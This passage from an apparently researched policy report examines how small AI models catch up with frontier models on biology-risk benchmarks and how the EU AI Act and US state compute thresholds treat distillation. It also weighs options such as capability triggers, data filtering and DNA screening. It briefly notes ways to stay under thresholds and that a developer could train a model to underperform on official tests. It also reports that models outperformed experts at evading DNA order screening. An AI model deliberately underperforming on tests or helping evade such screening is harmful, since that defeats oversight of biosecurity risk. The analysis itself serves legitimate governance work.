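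| Generating synthetic data that is public | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training another model whose weights the new one starts from | Counted | Probably counted |

Under the EU guidelines, a small model's compute total could depend on whether its synthetic training data is public. DeepSeek kept its 800,000 examples private, so the compute used to generate them counts towards the student models' totals. If DeepSeek had published them, that compute would not count, because the Commission considers public synthetic data hard to distinguish from other public text.

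This makes no practical difference for a distilled model, but it could for one pretrained on synthetic text. Alibaba reports using Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens for Qwen3. If the largest of them, with about 73 billion parameters, generated five trillion tokens, that would add 7 × 10²³ FLOP to Qwen3-32B's total and bring it to 7.8 × 10²⁴. The guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%, so Alibaba could in good faith report a figure below the threshold when the true figure was slightly above it.

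Two equally capable small models could fall on opposite sides of the threshold because only one reuses a larger model's weights. Suppose Meta wanted to shrink Llama 3.1 405B to 30 billion parameters. If it cut parts out of the model and retrained the rest, the small model's total would include the full 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the original, which would put it over the threshold. If Meta instead trained a new small model on Llama's answers, it would count only the compute used for the new training and for generating any private answers, and the total would stay below the threshold.

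The duties might still apply to Muse Glimmer, however, because the guidelines treat anything a provider does to a model after pretraining as part of that model's "lifecycle". They also mention distillation as a technique that makes it hard to separate one model from another. If Muse Glimmer counts as a later stage of Muse Spark, and Muse Spark exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, then the duties cover Muse Glimmer too. If it counts as a separate model, its total does not include its teacher's compute. The fact that the guidelines exclude the teacher's compute suggests that Muse Glimmer is a separate model, but they do not settle the question.

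#### When someone else modifies the model

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

A third of Qwen2.5-32B's training compute is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used less than a four-hundredth of that to train its student. For a model without systemic risk, only compute that directly updates the weights counts, so the compute used to generate the answers is excluded. If a company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP, and DeepSeek's student would be well below that too.

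The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly and materially changed an open-weight model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that such a change was significant. Even then, a modifier of Qwen2.5-32B would have only the ordinary duties of a general-purpose provider, limited to the modification.

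The state laws count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that this later training could push a model over the 10²⁶ threshold even if the original run did not. This is very unlikely for the small models in the table, whose original runs used at most 7% of the threshold.

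It is less clear whether the California and New York laws cover a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model already above 10²⁶ operations. The result would presumably still be a frontier model. But both states define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train one, and a company that adds a few hours of fine-tuning uses far less. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models as outside the New York law. Fine-tuning is not on that list, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

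### New York's lost clause on distillation

The original RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, covered some distilled models. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a frontier model under that version was either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model or its outputs at a compute cost of over $5 million.

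The amendments that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed the distillation clause, as Cooley confirms. They repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. The new definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation.

The clause would not have covered the models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, because R1 itself used only about a thirtieth of 10²⁶ FLOP. It would also have excluded most cheap models. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at half its peak speed, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Qwen3-32B is the only small model in the table that used more. The original law also applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute in total. The clause was aimed at models like Muse Glimmer, which a large company distils from its own frontier model. Whether it would have covered Muse Glimmer depends on compute and cost figures that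 Meta keeps private.

### Routes that do not depend on compute

The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* lists the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the training compute and the kinds of input and output among the criteria. The Act also lists benchmark results and the number of users. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

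A small model that matches last year's frontier would have trouble meeting the standard, however. The Commission has to find that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The guidelines state that this is not a fixed level and will change as capabilities increase. When Gemma 4 came out in April 2026, it was level with o3 on VCT but more than eight points behind GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested that month. **A lag of 9 to 17 months may therefore be enough to keep a small model out of reach of designation on capability alone, even if the older frontier model was dangerous.**

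Impact is another basis for classifying models, and wide use can give a model that impact. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This measure is awkward for open-weight models because their users don't need to register with anyone.

The Commission may also add benchmarks to the test for high-impact capabilities through a delegated act. Until it does, compute is the only trigger for notification under the guidelines, through either the 10²⁵ threshold itself or a large enough modification of a model already above it.

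No American state law includes a power like designation. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed SB 53 in response to opposition, partly by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. The final text acknowledges that models behind the frontier may pose a catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need another law.

Parts of California's law cover small models if their developer has also trained a frontier model. Its whistleblower protections apply to catastrophic risks from any of the developer's foundation models, so the developer could not lawfully retaliate against an employee responsible for safety who reported such a risk from a 30-billion-parameter model. The law also encourages, but does not require, these developers to report safety incidents involving their smaller models. The Illinois bill also encourages such reports. New York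 dropped its whistleblower protections when it amended the RAISE Act.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. Its recommendations must keep the term "frontier model" focused on models at the frontier of AI development, so if frontier models are trained with more compute, the department is more likely to recommend raising the threshold than lowering it.

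## What can oversight do if the lag is short?

If small models match earlier frontier models within about a year, a compute threshold cannot limit a dangerous ability to a few companies for long. Governments can still use the threshold to identify the companies most likely to reach that ability first. The lag then gives everyone else time to prepare, if somebody notices the ability early and the right measures are ready.

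### Do thresholds fail, or do they give warning?

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that fixed thresholds will probably fail because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. Better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Hooker adds that none of the policies justifies its threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and that researchers have predicted poorly which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that sells language models and so has a stake in the rules. Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes much the same case to policymakers.

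Puri worries more about harm from models below the threshold. Puri used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to simulate the computing needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns. Ten older data-centre processors, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would meet even the highest estimate. In these campaigns, the attacker mainly needs a large volume of convincing material. A biological attack also needs laboratory work, so the simulation doesn't show how much a small model would help with one.

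Another objection to training-compute thresholds is that a model trained below the threshold could match one above it if its user lets it compute for longer, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns. The evidence for this is stronger in mathematics than in biology, where repeated attempts at tacit-knowledge questions did not help gpt-oss.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds as a first filter. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with its abilities, which correlate with risk. Each correlation is loose, so the one between compute and risk is looser still. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a very crude proxy. They prefer it for the first step because a developer can estimate it before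 training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. They would then use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. They think Hooker's criticism overlooks this limited role.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hooker and Puri are right that compute thresholds do not keep capabilities out of smaller models, since small models trained below the EU threshold have matched several older frontier scores. But a threshold used as a filter only has to pick out the first model with a new ability. By Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4 took about twice the compute of the EU threshold, so the filter would have caught GPT-4, the first model to score 82% on WMDP-Bio. Developers of later frontier models mostly keep their compute figures private.

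Heim and Koessler also argue that developers cannot easily evade a threshold, because using less compute makes a model less capable. Distillation weakens that argument, because it can sharply raise a model's GPQA Diamond score with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The argument is stronger for WMDP-Bio, where reasoning training gave no such gain and scores depend mostly on pretraining.

### Why efficiency helps leaders and followers

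The case for treating the lag as preparation time comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They start from the money a developer spends on training:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the spending on compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper hardware improves f_h, and better training methods improve f_a. Either improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). It also increases the performance a given budget buys, so the developers with the biggest budgets move further ahead (the performance effect).

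Suppose that an ability requires a billion units of training, and that a dollar buys one unit at first and ten times as many after each step. A leader spending $100 million reaches the ability after one step. A company spending $1 million reaches it after three, when the leader's budget buys a hundred times the training required. A group with $10,000 needs five steps. The smaller spenders eventually get the ability too, but by then the leader can buy far more training than it requires.

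Pilz and colleagues report that the price-performance of AI hardware doubled about every two years, and that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every nine months. Together these give a gain of about 3.6-fold a year, so a tenfold step takes about 22 months. The price of training one image classifier fell at a similar rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. A company with 1% of the leader's budget is two steps behind, so it would follow more than three and a half years later.

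**The lag on VCT is only 9 to 17 months because most people who use a small model did not have to train it.** A rich company paid for the training and published the weights. Pilz and colleagues discuss this as an exception to their basic model, but it is the usual route for small models. They warn that publishing weights spreads a capability immediately and irreversibly. The preparation time depends less on the falling price of training than on what a few large developers decide to release.

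Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4, which widens their lead. A performance ceiling would narrow it, because extra compute would then help the leader little while followers kept improving. If an ability becomes dangerous at a fixed level, the lead helps only if someone can use the better model for defence. That works reasonably well in cybersecurity, where defenders can use a strong model to find flaws before attackers exploit them with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues doubt that it works as well in biology, which may favour the attacker.

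In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz define the "critical period" as the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless users. They suggest that governments may sometimes want to lengthen this period by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. That could delay the training of a new model, but it would not stop people from using a published model that runs on a gaming card.

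### What could be ready within ten months?

Suppose that a frontier model shows a dangerous ability in month 0, that large open-weight models have it by month 4, and that small ones have it by month 10. Both intervals are near the short end of the estimates. The time to spare is then:

time to spare = lag − time to notice − time to act

The table compares some measures with those dates. The times are rough judgements, except for the new law, which follows New York's timetable.

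| Measure | Time to act | Ready by month 4? | Ready by month 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run existing biology tests on the frontier model | Days to weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Warn governments and DNA suppliers | Weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict bulk use of the closed model's answers | Weeks | Yes | Yes, but open teachers now exist |
| Test an open model thoroughly before release | One to three months | Yes, if planned early | Yes |
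| Filter the training data of the next small models | Several months | No | Yes, if pretraining has not begun |
| Tighten DNA screening under existing rules | Several months | Partly | Probably |
| Pass a new law and bring it into force | Over a year | No | No |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after it was signed, which is longer than the ten-month window even without counting the months of debate beforehand. Legislators would need to give an agency powers in advance that it can use within weeks.

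Evaluators can take longer to notice a dangerous ability than small models take to match it. SecureBio's finding that Gemini 1.5 Pro had beaten the median virologist on VCT came at least 14 months after that model's release, since the same comparison includes o3, which was released in April 2025. If small models had matched Gemini 1.5 Pro after ten months, the warning would have come at least four months too late. The delay should be shorter now that the test exists, since SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release. But a new kind of dangerous ability might need a new test, which would take time to build.

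### Lowering the threshold

The simplest proposal is to lower the threshold until it covers small models. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover eight of the 12 models in the compute table, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B. It would still miss Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, although versions of both roughly match R1 on GPQA Diamond.

Catching all 12 would take a threshold of about 10²³ FLOP, which the European Commission already uses to recognise a general-purpose model. Training at that scale costs about $110,000 if an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, so a university laboratory could afford it.

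The threshold would also have to keep falling. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves every 8.4 months, with a range of 5.3 to 13. If the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ had tracked the same performance since the Act entered into force in August 2024, it would fall tenfold to 10²⁴ by December 2026, 28 months later. Across the estimate's range, it would fall to between about 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴. Kembery points out that nobody has settled what evidence or procedure should govern such updates.

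The number of models above a fixed compute threshold is also growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler see this as a possible reason to raise thresholds, because cheaper compute brings smaller companies under rules meant for the richest ones.

Puri's main argument against lower limits is that ordinary work uses more compute than the harmful campaigns. Puri profiled object recognition for self-driving cars, protein structure prediction, call transcription, spam detection and the training of recommendation systems, and found that each needed more compute than any of the simulated campaigns. One typical biomedical experiment used enough compute to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content.

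This is a strong argument against controlling access to hardware, because a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the experiment. It applies less to training thresholds, which attach duties to a finished model rather than ration compute. Whether a lower threshold makes sense depends on how heavy those duties are. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring developers to register a system puts little burden on them and gives governments a much better view of the field. Requiring developers to register models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and run a few standard tests on them seems proportionate. Applying the EU's full systemic-risk duties at that level would burden hundreds of developers, most of whose models pose little danger.

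### Counting the teacher's compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways to get comparable capabilities with much less compute. A regulator could add the teacher's training compute to the student's. Even then, the total for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, the best-documented case, would be below the EU threshold.

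If the teacher is above the threshold, the rule would cover too many models, because every student would inherit the teacher's full compute total, however weak the student was. DeepSeek's smallest student scored not far above guessing on GPQA Diamond, yet it would count as a frontier model if its teacher did. The rule would also need a way to count compute from several teachers, or from a teacher that had itself learned from another model.

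In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Fenwick doubts that distillation is a reliable way around the EU rules, because the Commission can also classify models by benchmarks and other indicators. A duty to disclose the teacher model would help the Commission do so, and nobody would have to decide how much of the teacher's compute counts toward the threshold.

### Triggering duties by capability

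*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as a better proxy for risk than compute and easier to evaluate than risk itself. A trigger based on capabilities would treat a 30-billion-parameter model and a trillion-parameter model alike if they could do the same things.

Basic testing takes little compute. If Gemma 4 31B writes 20,000 tokens for each of VCT's 322 questions, at two operations per parameter per token, the test takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One H100 running at half its peak speed would finish in under 15 minutes. Models usually run less efficiently than that, but the test would still take hours rather than weeks.

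A worst-case test costs far more. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing, which is more than most small developers can afford. A regulator could start with the cheap tests and require the worst-case test, perhaps at public expense, only for models that score highly on them.

Choosing the trigger score is harder. If it were o3's score on VCT, Gemma 4 would fall 0.3 points below it, and testers' results can differ by far more than that. Puri adds that benchmarks go out of date, and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the official test. The trigger should therefore be set some way below the level that causes concern, and the regulator should run the test itself on questions it keeps private.

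The level should also stay fixed unless the danger changes. Hooker proposes a dynamic threshold, set at a percentile of the models released each year, along with a risk index that combines several measures. A percentile would work badly for small models, because a threshold that rises with the frontier would always exempt models that trail by a year. If a model becomes dangerous at o3's level, it is still dangerous a year later, when that score may no longer be near the top.

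Capability tests cannot replace compute at the first step, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler's order of checking compute first and capabilities second still makes sense if the compute threshold is low and the first duty it triggers is light.

### Placing duties on large developers

Small models often come from very large companies. Google, Meta and Alibaba made the three small models with published VCT scores. Microsoft, LG and OpenAI made others that set or approached records for their size. A rule requiring large companies to test all their open-weight models before release would cover most of these, whatever their training compute.

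Such a rule fits Pilz and colleagues' argument better than a compute threshold does. They want the companies that invest the most to look for dangerous capabilities because those companies encounter them first. The same companies make many of the small models that later spread these capabilities, and they already have the staff and private tests needed for this work. The American state laws, by contrast, do not cover a company that trains no frontier model, however large the company is.

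The main weakness of a rule based on developer size is that it wouldn't reach everyone who can produce these models. DeepSeek's student model was the first small model to match o1-mini, and the next came from Stanford and its partners. Anyone can also modify a model once a large company has published it. The rule would therefore delay some releases and improve the testing of others, but a developer below the size limit could still publish first. It would also bind foreign companies only as far as they want access to the market it covers.

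### Limiting distillation from closed models

Closed-model companies usually forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using large numbers of fraudulent accounts to train on Claude's answers. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee the same month. Critics replied that AI companies had themselves trained on other people's work without permission. DeepSeek had answered earlier suspicions about R1 by saying that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it used contained many AI-written answers.

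Even if every accusation is true, stricter limits on closed models would probably do little about the biology scores of small models. The best-documented student models were trained with teacher models from the same company. DeepSeek used R1, Alibaba used larger Qwen models, and Meta used Muse Spark. Open-weight teachers are also available to everyone within months of the frontier, so the limits can lengthen only the first part of the lag.

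Distillation seems to transfer reasoning better than rare facts, so stopping developers from distilling closed models would slow progress in mathematics and coding more than in practical virology.

Enforcement is difficult as well. Companies can look for accounts that send millions of similar requests, but Stanford's s1 needed only 1,000 worked examples, few enough to pass for ordinary use. Companies can also show only a summary of a model's written reasoning, which makes its answers less useful for training, but honest users can then no longer check how the model reached its answer.

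### Filtering biology out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep knowledge of dangerous biology out of a small model. This suits open-weight models because the safeguard is part of the model, whereas a user can switch off a separate program that blocks harmful requests.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data by first using a program to flag documents containing at least two terms from a list of biology keywords. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main pretraining set. In the milder version, they used a small language model to review the flagged documents from the data for the last part of training, and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

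Filtering the training data lowered the 6.9-billion-parameter model's score on the stricter subset of WMDP-Bio by almost ten points. After correction for guessing, the score fell by about half. Based on the trend among Llama 3 models, making a model seven times smaller would have roughly the same effect, though that trend comes from the full test, not the subset. The filtered models also withstood later attempts to restore the knowledge for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

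OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss after roughly halving several biology datasets in its pretraining data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares the model with o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but did not have its biology data reduced. After OpenAI adjusted for refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general scores would predict.

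**The most likely explanation is that OpenAI halved the data, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it.** A model can usually still learn a fact when half the copies are removed, but not when all of them are. Earlier comparisons of WMDP-Bio scores suggested a gain of about 14 points for each tenfold increase in training text. At that rate, halving the text would lower the score by 14 × log₁₀ 2, or about four points. Halving only some of the biology text should lower it by less, and a loss that small would be hard to detect.

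The comparisons also differ in quality. O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with and without the filter, so they can attribute the difference to the data. OpenAI compared two separate products that may differ in size, training and other respects. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data, but the comparison tests only the halving, so it provides little evidence about whether that filter worked.

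Size alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, even though gpt-oss is far larger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering worked better on larger models. Removing whole documents left the largest model about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual words and phrases was equivalent to cutting compute 7,000-fold, and it reduced the model's knowledge of related biology less. Nobody has published a comparable test at the size of gpt-oss.

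Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, but left them about as good with other proteins. However, anyone with suitable data could restore the lost performance with few resources, so access to that data matters as much as the filter.

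The other weakness is that a filtered model can still use information it finds through search. Filtering also depends on every capable developer taking part. If four companies filter their small models and a fifth does not, a malicious user will choose the fifth company's model. Even so, filtering is among the few measures that could lengthen the lag for rare knowledge, where small models are already weakest, and it leaves most of their other uses intact.

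### What restrictions would cost

Small open models have advantages over models that users reach through a company's servers. A hospital can run one without sending patient records elsewhere, and a laboratory can keep using the same version for years. Kembery lists privacy, low energy use, quick responses and low cost, and adds that small models may be easier to audit. Users can also run them offline and keep them if a supplier changes its terms.

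Open-weight models also matter for safety research. O'Brien and colleagues argue that open weights increase transparency and spread power more widely, and they published their own models so that others could study the effects of filtering. Much of the evidence on stored facts, distillation and unlearning exists only because researchers could download models and change them. If only a few companies could do that work, outsiders would have to trust those companies' safety claims without checking them.

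Defenders of open release also argue that regulators should judge a model by the danger it adds beyond existing open models. OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss, which it expected to add little to what other open models could already do. The argument is fair for a single release but weaker as a general rule, because if every developer may publish a model slightly better than the last, each increase looks negligible while the total keeps rising. A fixed capability trigger would apply once those increases reached it, and would not affect the many small models that stay well below it.

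### Controls outside AI

Some controls work whichever model a person uses, because making a dangerous pathogen takes physical materials as well as knowledge. Many companies that make DNA to order check customers' requests for dangerous sequences. Pilz and colleagues suggest that this screening, together with controls on laboratory equipment, could prevent harm even when the knowledge is widely available. Puri recommends safeguards around the materials and datasets that an attack would need, but expects it to be hard to find all the weak points and coordinate so many sectors.

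Unlike rules for models, screening still works after a model's weights have spread, and it doesn't restrict what the model's other users can do. Suppliers can also update their checks faster than a legislature can pass a law, which matters if the lag is short. But coverage has to be wide, because a customer whom one supplier turns away can try another.

The *ABC-Bench* results are a reason not to rely on today's screening alone. At getting a DNA order past suppliers' checks, both open-weight models outscored the human experts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better still. If suppliers test their screening against each new frontier model as soon as it exists, they could fix the weaknesses it finds before small models can exploit them. On the illustrative timeline, they would have about ten months to do this.
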